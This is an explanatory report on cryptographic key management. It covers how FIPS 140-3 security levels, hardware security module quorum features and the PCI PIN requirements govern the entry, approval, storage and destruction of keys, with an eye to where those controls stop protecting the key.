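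ISO published a new edition of ISO/IEC 19790 in February 2025, but validation still uses the 2012 edition, with corrections from 2015. The 2019 Federal Register notice for FIPS 140-3 specifies the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 and the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 24759, so a new edition doesn't apply automatically. NIST still named the older editions in November 2025. The change log in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, which runs to 20 November 2026, records no switch to the new edition.

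The new edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), adds some requirements, removes others and rewords the rest. For example, it has a clause on a "plaintext trusted path" where the 2012 edition has one on a trusted channel. By ISO convention, an undated reference to a standard means the latest edition. A rule that requires "conformity with ISO/IEC 19790" could therefore point to requirements that the US programme doesn't yet test.

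### How each level identifies the operator

FIPS 140-3, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), lists eleven areas of security, and ISO/IEC 19790 defines up to four levels for each. Two of the areas determine who can enter or export a key. One covers roles, services and authentication, and the other covers "sensitive security parameters", which include keys, passwords and related values.

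| Level | How the module must authenticate operators | How people may enter or export a secret key by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No authentication required | In cleartext |
| 2 | At least by role | In cleartext |
| 3 | As individuals | Encrypted, or as components |
| 4 | As individuals, with more than one factor | Encrypted, or as components with multi-factor authentication for each |

Level 3 is the lowest level at which a module must be able to tell two administrators apart. At Level 2, both could log in with the same role password. From Level 2 upwards, the module itself must enforce the authentication rules, according to the *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements* (2020) by atsec, a company that tests modules. For instance, if the rules require passwords of at least eight characters, an instruction in the manual isn't enough, and the module has to reject shorter ones.

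A certificate gives one overall level and lists any areas with a different level. The overall level is the lowest the module achieved in any applicable area, so a Level 2 module may still meet Level 3 for authentication. A buyer who cares about key entry should look up the levels for the two relevant areas.

### Entering a cleartext key at Levels 3 and 4

Suppose a company wants to copy a 256-bit key-encrypting key into a Level 3 HSM at a second data centre. If the key arrives encrypted under another key that the HSM already holds, one authenticated operator can import it. If it arrives in cleartext, the company must use split knowledge and a trusted channel. With two XOR components, the procedure could go as follows:

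1. The first custodian logs in to the HSM under their own identity.
2. They enter the first component through the trusted channel.
3. The second custodian logs in separately and enters the second component the same way.
4. The HSM XORs the two components and stores the resulting key.

A trusted channel protects a key component from any person or device between the custodian and the module. A keypad wired directly to the HSM could provide one. If both custodians typed their components into an ordinary laptop, malware on it could record both and rebuild the key, even though neither custodian saw the other's component.

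When the HSM exports a cleartext key, it must likewise release the key as components and authenticate an operator separately for each one. At every security level, the HSM must encrypt anything secret it sends or receives over a wireless connection, including key components.

*FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020), the main document of the SP 800-140 series, sets two smaller requirements that protect a key during manual entry. The module must block its data output while someone enters the key, and it must check for typing errors, either with a checksum or by making the custodian enter the value twice. The error check catches honest mistakes, but a custodian who wants to spoil the key can type the same wrong component twice.

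At Level 3, a vendor could let custodians log in with only a password, so anyone who learned a custodian's password could log in as them. Level 4 also requires each custodian to use more than one factor, such as a smart card and a PIN.

### How laboratories check the split

The split knowledge test applies only if "the module employs split knowledge procedures". A vendor whose module never accepts or releases cleartext keys can skip it. When the test applies, reconstructing the key must require at least two components, a minimum that NIST's definition of a key share does not set. Both a pair of XOR components and a 2-of-3 threshold scheme meet this requirement.

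Schaffer requires the vendor to state how many components are needed to rebuild the key, and to explain why having one fewer reveals nothing about the key except its length. This is essentially the no-information rule in NIST's key-management guide, so splitting a key into two halves that are joined to rebuild it fails this requirement too.

The tester mostly checks this part of the standard by reviewing documentation. They verify that the documentation requires at least two components and that the vendor's explanation is accurate. If anything is unclear, the vendor must supply more information, because "the burden of proof is on the vendor". This is a reasonable way to check secrecy, since a laboratory could watch a module split a thousand keys without noticing that its components leaked one bit.

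These checks are a small part of a validation. In 2020 atsec counted 480 test requirements at Level 3, of which 55 were about managing keys and other sensitive parameters. Most of those 55 do not involve splitting keys.

### What changed from FIPS 140-2

Many contracts and industry rules still cite FIPS 140-2. Its wording on manual key entry at Levels 3 and 4 was close to the current wording.

| Subject | FIPS 140-2 | FIPS 140-3 |
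|---|---|---|
| Form of the key | Encrypted, or as cleartext components | Encrypted, or as components |
| Route for cleartext components | Directly into the module, for example by a trusted path or attached cable | Through a trusted channel |
| Authentication | Separate for each component | Separate and identity-based for each component, with multiple factors at Level 4 |
| Components needed to rebuild the key | At least two | At least two |
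| Secrecy of the original key if one component is missing | Vendor's documentation must prove it | Vendor must give a rationale, which the tester checks |

atsec lists the trusted channel and multi-factor authentication as new requirements for split knowledge. The first is a smaller change than it looks, because FIPS 140-2 already barred cleartext components from passing through other systems that might store or combine them. It also already required identity-based authentication at Level 3. The real addition is multi-factor authentication at Level 4.

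NIST's guidance on key entry, IG 9.5.A, has changed little since then. According to NIST, the last change was in April 2025, when NIST corrected the references in a footnote.

### Whether Level 3 means dual control

The best-known Level 3 rule on key entry involves two custodians, but it covers only cleartext keys, so a Level 3 certificate does not by itself mean dual control. The table shows what the standard requires for other operations on a Level 3 module.

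| Operation | What the module must do | Must a second person take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Enter or export a cleartext key | Use at least two components, with separate authentication for each | Yes in intention, but the module can check only credentials |
| Enter or export an encrypted key | Authenticate one operator | No |
| Use a key already in the module | Authenticate one operator | No |
| Change the module's settings | Authenticate one operator in the right role | No |
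| Destroy the keys | Provide a way to erase them | No |

Even for cleartext keys, FIPS 140-3 requires only separate authentications. If the company issues both custodians' cards and PINs to one employee, the HSM will authenticate two valid identities and accept both components. The company has to make sure two people hold the credentials.

A company can also avoid the two-custodian procedure by moving the key in encrypted form. This protects the key only if no single person controls the encrypting key. For example, an administrator could generate a key on a laptop, import it into the HSM and keep a copy. If the HSM's settings allow it, the administrator can then export other keys encrypted under the imported one and decrypt them on the laptop. One person would then have all the exported keys in plaintext, even though they left the HSM encrypted, as the standard requires.

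Ordinary use of an HSM raises a similar problem. The HSM can return a file's data key to a server over an encrypted session without a second person approving the request. The key doesn't leave the HSM in cleartext, but the server then has it in memory.

The standard doesn't require a quorum for any of these operations. atsec notes that a module must support the role of crypto officer, who sets up and manages it, but no longer has to support a separate user role. A vendor could therefore validate a module whose only role is crypto officer, held by one person.

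Elsewhere in the standard, the closest requirement to dual control applies to modules that encrypt or decrypt automatically, without a request from an operator. atsec writes that "two independent actions are required to activate this capability". The rule is meant to prevent a single error from turning the feature on, and it does not require two people. A vendor could meet it with two software flags that the same crypto officer sets.

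A vendor can still build in a quorum and include it in the validation. Each validated module has a public security policy that sets out its operating rules, which ISO/IEC define to include any additional rules the module imposes. Schaffer requires the vendor to document its own functional testing and provide assurance that the module behaves as the policy describes. If the policy requires three of five administrators for every export, the laboratory can hold the vendor to that claim. When the policy makes the quorum optional, buyers have the same certificate whether or not they turn it on.

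HSMs differ in how they enforce a quorum, so a buyer who wants dual control needs to check the module's security policy as well as its security level. The policy should show whether the module can release cleartext keys, which operations need a quorum, and whether an administrator can turn the quorum off.

### What a certificate covers

A validation may require little of the people who handle keys. An example is certificate 5581 in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016, last updated November 2026), which covers the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library that provides encryption to Go programs. The certificate is active until 12 November 2031. Its overall level is 1, and physical security doesn't apply because the module is only software.

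An AI developer could use this library to write a program that encrypts model weights, and truthfully say that the program uses a module validated to FIPS 140-3. However, a Level 1 module doesn't have to authenticate anyone, so whoever controls the program could give the module any key or read the key from the computer's memory. A rule that requires only "a validated module" allows this, so a rule meant to control access to keys must also specify the module's level and type.

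The certificate's caveat limits the validation to the module's approved mode and gives "no assurance of minimum security" for keys loaded from outside. If an employee chooses a predictable key and loads it, the library will still encrypt the weights correctly, but an attacker can guess the key. The organisation therefore needs its own procedure for generating keys and a record that staff followed it.

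A Level 3 hardware certificate offers much more protection against theft from the device, but it has similar limits. It doesn't cover whom the buyer chooses as custodians, whether they understand the commands they approve, or where they keep their cards. ISO/IEC state that conformity "is not sufficient to ensure that a module is secure", and that an organisation's controls are only as effective as the way it administers its policies and procedures.

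NIST's *Validated Modules* adds several cautions for buyers. Vendors write the module descriptions, and NIST doesn't verify them. The standard sets no supply-chain requirements, so a certificate doesn't show who owns the vendor or how reliable it is. NIST advises buyers to get a signed letter from the vendor that identifies the certificate, and to compare it with the official entry. Each entry applies to a stated version, so for an HSM guarding valuable keys, a buyer would also want to check that the installed firmware is that version.

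Configuration can matter as much as the version. A technical blog post, 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), reports a sales engineer's claim that over 90 per cent of one HSM vendor's customers who buy the validated models turn off the validated mode. One anonymous remark is weak evidence for that figure, but the certificate doesn't prevent customers from turning the mode off. The post also says that validation doesn't cover access control around the module. This is true of the buyer's building and network, but from Level 2 upwards the laboratory tests how the module authenticates its operators.

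### FIPS 140-2 certificates after September 2026

NIST moved the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to its historical list on 21 September 2026 but did not revoke them (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). A revoked certificate no longer counts as evidence of compliance, but NIST lets agencies keep using a module with a historical certificate if they assess and accept the risk. They can also buy such modules for existing systems, but should not include them in new ones.

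When an HSM's certificate becomes historical, NIST stops updating the certificate to reflect its latest guidance, which may have restricted an algorithm or a way of using the module. The device itself is no weaker than before, and its rules on entering cleartext keys stay the same. Those rules are nearly as strict as the ones in FIPS 140-3.

Buyers of new systems may have fewer modules to choose from for a while. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, reported that 285 modules were under review for FIPS 140-3 in July 2026 and another 234 were in laboratory testing. If a cloud provider's planned module is still awaiting validation, FedRAMP tells the provider either to adopt it early or to stay with a historical module. The provider must record either choice as a risk.

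## How hardware security modules enforce operator quorums

FIPS 140-3 leaves quorums to manufacturers, who use the term "m-of-n" for two mechanisms. In a secret-splitting quorum, the HSM cannot reconstruct a secret it needs until m people supply their shares. In an approval-counting quorum, the HSM already holds the whole key, and its software blocks the operation until it has counted m valid approvals. Under either mechanism, the quorum may cover only administration, in which case a single program can keep using the keys without anyone's approval.

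### What an attacker has to defeat

Entrust uses secret splitting in its nShield HSMs. An ordinary server stores the keys that programs use, but only in encrypted form. According to Entrust's *nShield Security World v13.9.6 Management Guide* (2026), each smart card in an "operator card set" holds a fragment of the keys that decrypt these stored keys. If the set requires three of its five cards, an attacker who copies the server's files and steals two cards still can't decrypt the stored keys. A software flaw that made the HSM skip counting the cards wouldn't help either, because the HSM would still be missing the third fragment.

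The attacker needs a third card, the passphrase for each card that has one, and an HSM from the same "Security World", Entrust's name for a group of HSMs and cards linked by one top-level key. Alternatively, the attacker can wait until three cardholders have loaded the key. The HSM then holds the whole key, and anyone who controls the server can send the HSM requests to use it.

With approval counting, an attacker can steal the credentials of m approvers or attack the counting process. A flaw in the counting software, a false entry in the list of approvers or a lowered threshold could each allow an operation with too few approvals.

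However, approval counting makes it easier to remove an approver, because that person's signature stops counting once the organisation deletes their public key from the list. Old cards are harder to retire. Entrust warns that after a company replaces its administrator cards, the old ones still work with old copies of the server's data, such as those on backup tapes, and it recommends erasing the old set immediately.

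Some cloud HSMs count approvals, but Microsoft's Azure Managed HSM protects recovery by splitting a secret. In the example in Microsoft's *az keyvault security-domain* documentation, the customer supplies three public keys and sets a quorum of two, so two shares are needed to decrypt the recovery file. Microsoft recommends at least three key pairs so that no one person controls recovery.

### Loading a key with a card set

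Suppose a company protects a key-encrypting key with a 3-of-5 operator card set on an nShield HSM. Loading the key goes roughly as follows:

1. A program on the server requests the key, and the server passes the encrypted copy to the HSM.
2. Three cardholders insert their cards and enter any passphrases. Each card and the HSM carry out a challenge-response exchange, which works only if they belong to the same Security World.
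3. The HSM combines the three fragments and uses the result to decrypt the key internally.
4. The program sends requests to the HSM, which carries them out with the loaded key.
5. If audit logging is on, the HSM records the presentation of the cards. According to Entrust's *Audit Logging*, it signs the log with a private key that it holds, so a reviewer can detect later changes.

With an ordinary card set, the HSM keeps the key loaded only while the last card remains in the reader. The company can instead create a "persistent" set, which keeps the key loaded after the holders remove their cards, until the program disconnects, a preset time limit passes or the power fails. Once a set is created, the company cannot change it from one type to the other.

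By default, the log doesn't record each use of the key. It would show that three cards were present at 9 a.m., but not how many files the program decrypted afterwards. The company can turn on usage logging when it generates the key, and Entrust recommends doing so for important keys that are rarely used. Since version 13.9, audit logging itself is on by default in new Security Worlds, but an administrator can decline it during setup. One reason to decline is that audit logging can't be combined with a mode in which several HSMs share work as a single pool.

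### Deleting a cloud HSM by counting approvals

Google Cloud's single-tenant HSM service, which gives a customer exclusive use of a group of HSM partitions, requires a minimum of two approvals from three quorum members. The customer creates each member's private signing key outside Google Cloud so that Google never has it, according to Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview*.

Suppose the customer wants to delete its HSM instance, which permanently destroys every key in it. Google Cloud's *Create and manage a Single-tenant Cloud HSM instance* sets out these steps:

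1. Someone with the proposer role creates a proposal that names the instance and the operation, here deletion.
2. The service generates challenges, which are pieces of data for the members to sign.
3. Two members each sign a challenge with their private key.
4. Someone with the quorum member role uploads the signatures, and the proposal's status changes to approved.
5. Someone with the executor role runs the deletion, at most 24 hours after the proposal was created.

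The proposal also records approvals. The fields in Google Cloud's *Class QuorumParameters (3.11.0)* include the number of approvals required, the challenges, and the public keys of the members who approved. A reviewer can therefore see which keys signed, but needs the customer's records to know who held them.

If the customer loses too many signing keys, it loses administrative control. A quorum must also approve a refresh of the instance at least every 120 days. Otherwise the service disables the instance, which stops ordinary use of the keys it holds.

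### Which operations a quorum can cover

The table compares the two products above with CloudHSM, the HSM service of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business.

| Operation | Entrust nShield | AWS CloudHSM | Google Cloud single-tenant HSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | Administrator quorum to add an HSM to an existing Security World | Not on AWS's list of quorum operations | All members must sign |
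| Changing users or cardholders | Administrator quorum to replace a card set | Quorum available | Quorum required |
| Exporting a key | No quorum. Level 3 mode blocks export in cleartext | Quorum available for export in encrypted form | Not among the quorum operations |
| Recovery from backup | Administrator quorum | Not on the list | Not among the quorum operations |
| Changing the threshold | The card-replacement utility keeps the original threshold | Quorum available | Impossible after setup |
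| Using a key | Operator quorum to load it, if the company chose a card set | Quorum available for signing. Encryption and decryption are not on the list | No quorum |

Creating a key often takes only one person. Google Cloud requires a special role but no quorum. On an nShield HSM in Level 3 mode, one card from any administrator or operator set is enough, even if the set has a threshold of three. In the default mode, which corresponds to Level 2, creating a key or a new operator card set needs no authorisation.

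Thales, another manufacturer, sells its Luna HSMs with either password or quorum authentication. Thales' *Audit Logging* describes both configurations as FIPS 140-3 Level 3, but Thales' *Multifactor Quorum Authentication* lists dual control as "not available" with passwords. A buyer who asks only for a Level 3 Luna could therefore get one that can't enforce dual control.

A high threshold for one operation also does little good if fewer people can gain access to the same key through another. Entrust lets a company set a separate threshold for each administrative operation. Suppose the company requires four administrator cards to add an HSM but only one to replace an operator card set. By default, replacement can transfer existing keys to a new set. One administrator with access to the server's data could then move a key from a 3-of-5 set to a new set that needs only one card. To prevent this,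 the company could raise the threshold for replacement. It could instead turn off key recovery, but it would then risk losing keys when cards fail.

AWS has a similar problem with the operation that changes quorum values. It sets one value for managing users and another for changing quorum values. AWS states that the first must never exceed the second, but its worked example starts by requiring two approvals for user management and only one for quorum changes. A single administrator then raises the second value to two. An auditor should check both values.

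### Why one program may still be able to use the key

Suppose a company protects its Google Cloud instance with a 3-of-5 quorum. A file server has a credential that lets it send encrypted data keys to the HSM and get them back decrypted under one key-encrypting key. At 9 a.m. an attacker steals that credential. At ten requests a second, the attacker can obtain 288,000 decrypted data keys by 5 p.m., and the quorum members receive no request to approve any of them.

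As designed, the quorum stops the attacker from deleting the instance or adding a false member, but the attacker doesn't need to do either to decrypt the weights. Google Cloud says that using a key, once someone has created it, "doesn't require special permissions" beyond those for its other HSM keys. If the company encrypts a file of model weights under one data key, a single request is enough to decrypt it.

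The quorum can also slow the company's response. Disabling the instance stops all use of its keys, but it needs three approvals and then takes 15 to 30 minutes. Withdrawing the credential's ordinary permission would probably be quicker.

nShield allows the same arrangement. A "module-protected" key needs neither a card nor a passphrase, and any copy of the right program can use it on a server with an HSM from the Security World. Entrust recommends this for web servers that must restart without waiting for anyone. The administrator cards can stay in a safe while the program uses the key.

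A company can require operator cards instead, but its software may not support a quorum larger than one. The standard version of PKCS #11, a common interface between programs and HSMs, supports only card sets with a threshold of one, although Entrust offers an extension for higher thresholds. Delinea, which makes the password-management program Secret Server, tells customers who protect Secret Server's keys with an operator card set to use "a quorum of 1". Several people can hold cards in such a set, but any one of them can load the key.

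Some HSMs support quorums on individual keys. According to AWS's *The quorum category in CloudHSM CLI*, the customer sets a key's quorum when generating, importing or unwrapping it. An example command in AWS's *使用 CloudHSM CLI 生成对称通用机密密钥*, a Chinese-language page on generating secret keys, sets a quorum of four for managing the key and two for using it. However, signing is the only use of a key on AWS's list of operations that can require a quorum. Unwrapping an encrypted key into the HSM can also require one, but decryption is not listed, so a program could apparently have the HSM decrypt an encrypted data key as ordinary data without any approvals.

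Requiring a quorum to approve every use would be impractical for a server that needs thousands of data keys an hour. A compromise is to let the quorum authorise a key for a limited period or number of uses. One nShield mode, designed to meet a European standard for trust services, lets the customer set these limits for certain keys, such as 20 uses in an hour before the key needs authorising again. A stolen credential would still work within those limits, but it would do much less damage.

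### What the approvers agree to

A cardholder who inserts a card in an nShield HSM helps to load a key but doesn't approve any particular file or message. Entrust states that a Security World can check whether a user is authorised to use a key, but can't prevent fraudulent use or verify that the message sent with the key is accurate. If three cardholders load a key so that a program can decrypt one file, the program can then use it to decrypt others.

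In AWS's older command-line tool for managing users, approvers sign a "quorum token", a small file that identifies the requester and a broad category of operation. In an example from AWS, an officer called officer1 requests a token for user management, and both officer1 and officer2 sign it. Officer1 can then use it to create a user, delete a user or change another user's password. Officer2 might sign believing that officer1 will create an account for a new colleague, and officer1 could instead delete an existing account.

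The AWS example also shows that the requester's own signature can count toward the quorum, so with a threshold of two, only one other person has to agree. NIST's rule on dual authorization does not prohibit this either.

The token works for one operation, and only while the requester stays logged in. It has a validity period, but AWS says the requester can still use the token after that period ends. The period is therefore the minimum time the HSM will keep the token, so an approver can't rely on it as a deadline.

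Google Cloud's proposals are more specific. For example, a proposal to remove a member includes that member's public key, and the 24-hour limit stops anyone from using an approval months later. But the members sign a challenge, and Google Cloud's instructions don't specify whether the challenge describes the operation. A member who signs a challenge sent by a colleague, without looking up the proposal, could approve an operation they haven't seen.

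The Swiss manufacturer Securosys ties approvals more closely to each use of a key. Securosys says that in its approval system for signing transactions, the HSM checks the approvals against the key's rules and the "specific payload", meaning the data to be signed. Two people's approvals for a $1,000 payment therefore shouldn't work for a $1 million payment. The approvers still need a trustworthy display, because a compromised computer could show them $1,000 while sending $1 million for their signatures.

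Securosys also lets customers set a minimum and maximum time between the HSM's timestamp for a request and the submission of an approval. The minimum gives people time to notice a suspicious request, and the maximum prevents old approvals from accumulating. A key can also require separate quorums from several groups, such as two of three security officers and one of two executives.

### Whether m approvals come from m people

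As with key entry at Level 3, an HSM checks only credentials, so one person who controls enough cards or signing keys can meet a quorum alone.

Google Cloud's setup guide has the reader create all three quorum members' private keys as files on one computer, for demonstration purposes. If a customer kept those files, one employee could supply both signatures needed for a quorum of two. Google Cloud recommends physical tokens for real use, but its approval command accepts several signatures at once, so one person with two tokens could still sign twice and upload both signatures.

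Separate passphrases help if different people choose them and keep them secret. However, a company can create a Security World that lets the administrator quorum replace a forgotten passphrase without knowing the old one. Whoever controls that quorum could then reset the passphrases on any operator cards they obtain.

The choice of m and n also determines whether two groups can act independently. With a 2-of-5 set, two pairs of people holding different cards could each use the key without the other. Entrust recommends making n less than twice m, as in 3-of-5 or 5-of-9, so that only one full quorum of cards can exist at a time. If an organisation knows where three of its five cards are and has erased any older sets, it can be sure that nobody else has enough cards to load the key.

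## What the payment industry requires during a key's life

An HSM can check a card or password but can't verify who is using it, so an organisation also needs rules for its staff. The card industry's rules are more detailed than NIST's. The PCI Security Standards Council's PIN requirements specify what people must do with a key from generation to destruction, including how to build the room where they print it. Version 3.1 dates from March 2021, and Visa (2021) made it compulsory for new assessments from that October.

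### What a PIN key protects

When a customer types a PIN at a shop, the terminal encrypts it. The PIN may then pass through several companies before reaching the bank that issued the card. At each company, an HSM decrypts the PIN with the incoming link's key and re-encrypts it with the next link's key, without revealing it to the staff. Anyone who learns a link's key and records its traffic can read every PIN that crosses it. If a link carries a million PINs a day, a key that leaks on Monday morning exposes about five million by Friday night.

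Companies can replace these PIN keys by sending each other new ones encrypted under a shared key-encrypting key. If that key leaks, it exposes all the PIN keys sent under it. The Council limits the damage by requiring a different key for each link between two organisations (Requirement 17-1) and different keys in every terminal (20-1).

Suppose a payment processor and a bank want to share a new 128-bit key-encrypting key. They don't already share a key that could encrypt it and aren't using public-key methods, so people have to carry it. The processor creates two full-length components and sends them to the bank.

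### Generating the key

The processor must generate the components inside a secure cryptographic device, the Council's term for tamper-resistant hardware such as an HSM (5-1). It has three choices:

- an HSM or terminal with the Council's own approval
- an HSM certified to Level 3 or higher under FIPS 140-2 or 140-3
- another secure device whose random number generator an independent laboratory has certified against SP 800-22, a set of statistical tests from NIST.

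The last choice gives the least assurance. If a manufacturer builds a generator that always starts from a value the manufacturer knows, the output can pass every statistical test and the manufacturer can still predict it. Such a generator would break the wider rule in 5-1 that nobody should be able to tell that some keys are more probable than others.

The general aim of Requirement 6 is that nobody can compromise key generation without "collusion between at least two trusted individuals". No one person may ever be able to learn any part of the cleartext key or obtain all its components (6-1.2). Each custodian may see only the component assigned to them (6-1.1). Before generating a key, staff must inspect the equipment for signs of tampering, such as an unfamiliar cable (6-1.4). They must also make sure that nobody can watch the process directly or through a camera, including a phone camera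 (6-1.5).

The processor also can't let a cleartext component pass through the memory of an ordinary office computer (6-2). A computer that staff use only for loading keys is acceptable if it meets further conditions. The rule is stricter than the NIST guidance, which accepts a validated software module on an ordinary machine.

### Printing the components

If the processor puts the components on paper, it must print them inside blind mailers, which hide the contents until someone opens them, or seal them in tamper-evident packaging immediately after printing (6-3). The printer must be under dual control, and the processor can't use it for anything else or connect it to a network.

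The room has its own rules:

| Subject | What the Council requires | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Walls | Solid material from floor to ceiling | 6-3.1 |
| Windows | Locked, alarmed and covered or otherwise positioned so that nobody can see in | 6-3.2 |
| Entry | Two people, with a badge system that enforces "anti-pass-back" | 6-3.3 |
| One person left alone | An alarm after more than 30 seconds | 6-3.3 |
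| Cameras | A view of the door, any safes and the equipment, even in the dark | 6-3.4 and 6-3.7 |
| Recordings | Kept for at least 45 days, where people with access to the room can't reach them | 6-3.6 and 6-3.9 |

Anti-pass-back stops a badge from opening the door again until its holder has left, so an employee who has gone in can't let a colleague in by handing the badge back. Together with the alarm, it makes the room an electronic version of the military's no-lone zone.

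The cameras must show who used the printer but not what it printed. They also must not have a view of any keypad or combination lock (6-3.8), since anyone watching the recording could learn the code. The 45-day minimum for keeping recordings is short for investigating an insider. If the processor discovers in June that someone copied a component in March, it may have no recording left, although it should still have the written log.

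The Council also requires companies to forbid certain ways of handling keys (6-6). Staff may not read a component aloud, leave it on voicemail, fax it, write it in a procedure manual or tape it to a device. Assessors are supposed to open a random sample of cash machines and check that nobody has stuck a key value inside (12-1.f).

### Sending the components to the bank

The processor must send the two components through different communication channels, such as two courier companies (8-1). Sending them on different days with the same courier isn't enough. NIST's rule on separate distribution doesn't specify whether it would be.

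With threshold shares, the processor may need more than two channels, because no single channel is allowed to carry enough shares to rebuild the key. In a 3-of-5 scheme, each courier can take at most two shares, so sending all five at the same time requires three couriers.

Each paper component travels in a numbered, tamper-evident bag whose authenticity the recipient can check. An ordinary courier bag with a number on it doesn't qualify (9-5). The processor sends the bank the number by a separate route, and the bank's custodian compares it with the number on the bag before using the component. If a thief moved the component to a new bag, the numbers wouldn't match, unless the thief could also change the number the processor sends.

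Components may not be sent by email, even encrypted email, unless a secure device encrypted the component first (8-3). The Council's reasons are that an ordinary computer holds the component in memory just before encrypting it and just after decrypting it, and that support staff can often recover the cleartext of encrypted messages from a corporate email system.

The processor could instead ship an HSM with the key already inside. The HSM must not operate until two people enable it, and the cards or passwords that enable it must travel by a separate channel (8-1). If the two companies already have a way to encrypt the key, they don't need the couriers, but the encrypting key must generally be at least as strong as the key it encrypts (10-1). RSA, a public-key algorithm, is an exception. An RSA key with 112 bits of strength may encrypt a 128-bit AES key.

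### Loading the key

At the bank, the two custodians load the components into an HSM under both dual control and split knowledge (12-1). The main steps are as follows:

1. The custodians check that no camera can see the entry of the components, and inspect the equipment and cables for anything that might record them (13-1 and 14-2).
2. Each custodian takes out their own sealed component and checks the bag. They open it only immediately before use (13-7).
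3. The first custodian enters their component privately into a secure device (13-6). An ordinary keyboard attached to the HSM is forbidden (13-2).
4. The second custodian enters the other component in the same way.
5. The HSM combines the components, for instance with XOR, and the resulting key exists only inside it (12-4).
6. The custodians compare a check value to make sure the key is right (15-1).
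7. Someone records the date, the time, the people involved and the number of devices loaded (14-3).

For an AES key, the HSM calculates the check value by using the key to produce an authentication code for a block of zeros, and shows at most the first 40 bits. The processor calculated the same value when it generated the key, so a mismatch reveals either a typing error or the attack in which a custodian changes one bit of a component. The custodian can't predict how the change will affect the check value, and has only about one chance in a trillion of matching the original.

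A 40-bit check value gives some information about the key. Someone with one component and the check value of the whole key could in principle rule out all but one in about a trillion candidates. Nobody knows how to work backwards from the check value to the key, so in practice they would have to test the 2^128 candidates one at a time, which is infeasible. The CRC discussed earlier is more dangerous because its arithmetic is easy to reverse, so an attacker could skip the wrong keys without testing them.

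Two of the loading rules are hard to reconcile. Rule 13-1 allows a secure device to transfer a cleartext key only when it has "uniquely identified" at least two authorised people. Rule 12-3 allows two custodians to each hold half of the password if a key-loading device supports only one, but such a device can't identify who typed either half. An organisation that borrows these rules should keep 13-1 and drop the exception in 12-3 for older equipment.

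### Storing and using the key

A secret key may exist in only three forms (21-1): inside a secure device, encrypted under a key of equal or greater strength, or as at least two components or shares. A whole key printed on paper and kept in a two-lock safe would break this rule, even though NIST's storage rules allow this. As an exception, the Council lets facilities that inject keys into terminals have cleartext keys outside a secure device while they work in a secure room.

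If the bank keeps its two components as a backup, only the authorised custodians may have access to each one (13-5). Each time a custodian returns a component to storage, it goes into a bag with a new number, which appears in the log. An assessor compares the number on the bag in the safe with the last log entry and traces the sequence back at least as far as the previous audit (12-2). A custodian who secretly opened the bag would have to put the component in a different one, which would break the sequence.

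Requirements 17 to 20 restrict what the HSM may do with the key, but nobody has to approve each use. A key-encrypting key may encrypt only other keys (19-1), and the bank can't use a production key in a test system (19-4). If the bank temporarily uses a production HSM for testing, it must first delete all the keys from it, and afterwards restore them under dual control and split knowledge (19-5).

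Encrypted keys must also be in "key blocks", which attach a label stating what each key is for and make any change to the label detectable (18-3). Without this protection, an attacker who got into the processor's database could relabel an encrypted PIN key as a key for ordinary data, and the HSM could then decrypt customers' PINs and return them as ordinary data. With a key block, the relabelled key fails an integrity check and the HSM rejects it. The Council phased this rule in between June 2019 and January 2025, starting with service providers' internal systems and ending with shop terminals and cash machines.

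Key blocks protect against misuse after the loading ceremony, when the quorum of custodians is no longer present to prevent it. But someone with a stolen credential can still request any operation that the key block's label allows.

### Replacing and destroying the key

The bank's custodian must examine each bag for tampering before opening it (9-2). If there are signs of tampering, the bank must assess them and document its analysis. It must replace the key if it confirms that someone compromised a component and that one person could now know the whole key. If the key has two components, the second condition is likely to be met, because whoever opened one bag may be the custodian of the other component, or may have shown that custodian what was inside.

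The bank and the processor must then destroy all the components and replace every key encrypted under the combined key. If they replaced only the key-encrypting key, an attacker who had recorded encrypted PIN keys in transit could still decrypt them. Even full replacement doesn't protect PINs that the attacker has already recorded, because the attacker can decrypt them with the old PIN keys.

When the people assigned to passwords that enforce dual control change, the bank must change those passwords (14-5), but this rule doesn't require the bank to change the key.

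Destroying a key includes removing every trace of it, and the Council mentions printer ribbons, waste paper and the memory of loading devices (6-4). If a separate device generated the key, the operator must erase the key and any secret seed from that device immediately after the transfer. An electronic key-loading device must not retain a key that it has successfully transferred (13-4.4), and an assessor can test this by trying to make it output the same key twice. After loading a component from a smart card or memory stick, custodians must either erase the component or, if they may need to load it again, store the card or stick securely under dual control (13-3).

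Assessors check destruction partly by watching it and partly by reading records of past destructions. The rules require several other records during the key's life:

| Event | What the record must include | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Generating a key-encrypting key or other high-level key | Date, time, key identifier, purpose, names and signatures, bag numbers and device serial numbers | 7-2 |
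| Loading a key | Date, time, people involved and number of devices | 14-3 |
| Moving a card or physical key that enables loading | Its removal from storage and return, with bag numbers | 14-4 |
| Finding signs of tampering on a bag | The analysis of whether someone compromised the component | 9-2 and 18-2 |

A signature on these logs is evidence that a named person took part, which an HSM's record that a card was used doesn't provide. But two custodians who agree to conceal something can both sign a false entry.

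### Who may be a custodian

Each component or share must have one or more specified custodians (21-2.3). The company keeps a list of the custodians and their designated backups, and only they may handle an unsealed component before dispatch or after arrival (9-3). Only authorised custodians may put components into the tamper-evident bags, inspect the bags on receipt and check their numbers (9-4). A mailroom clerk may therefore pass on a sealed bag but may not open it.

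Backup custodians keep the company running when someone is ill, but they also add people who can reveal a component. If a two-component key has one custodian for each component, only one pair of people can collude to rebuild it. Giving each custodian a backup raises the number of such pairs to four.

Nobody can serve as custodian or backup for both components. If the custodian of the second component were also the backup for the first, that person could open both bags during a colleague's holiday and rebuild the key alone. Requirement 21-2.4 prohibits this: no custodian may have access to enough components or shares to reconstruct the key. With one backup for each component, the processor and the bank each need four people.

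The ban covers shares that custodians knew in the past as well as those they hold now. In the Council's example of a key with a 2-of-3 threshold, if a custodian gives up share A, the company can't later assign them share B or C, because they may remember share A. A company therefore needs a history of who has held each share, since a list of current custodians could look correct even if one of them knew the whole key.

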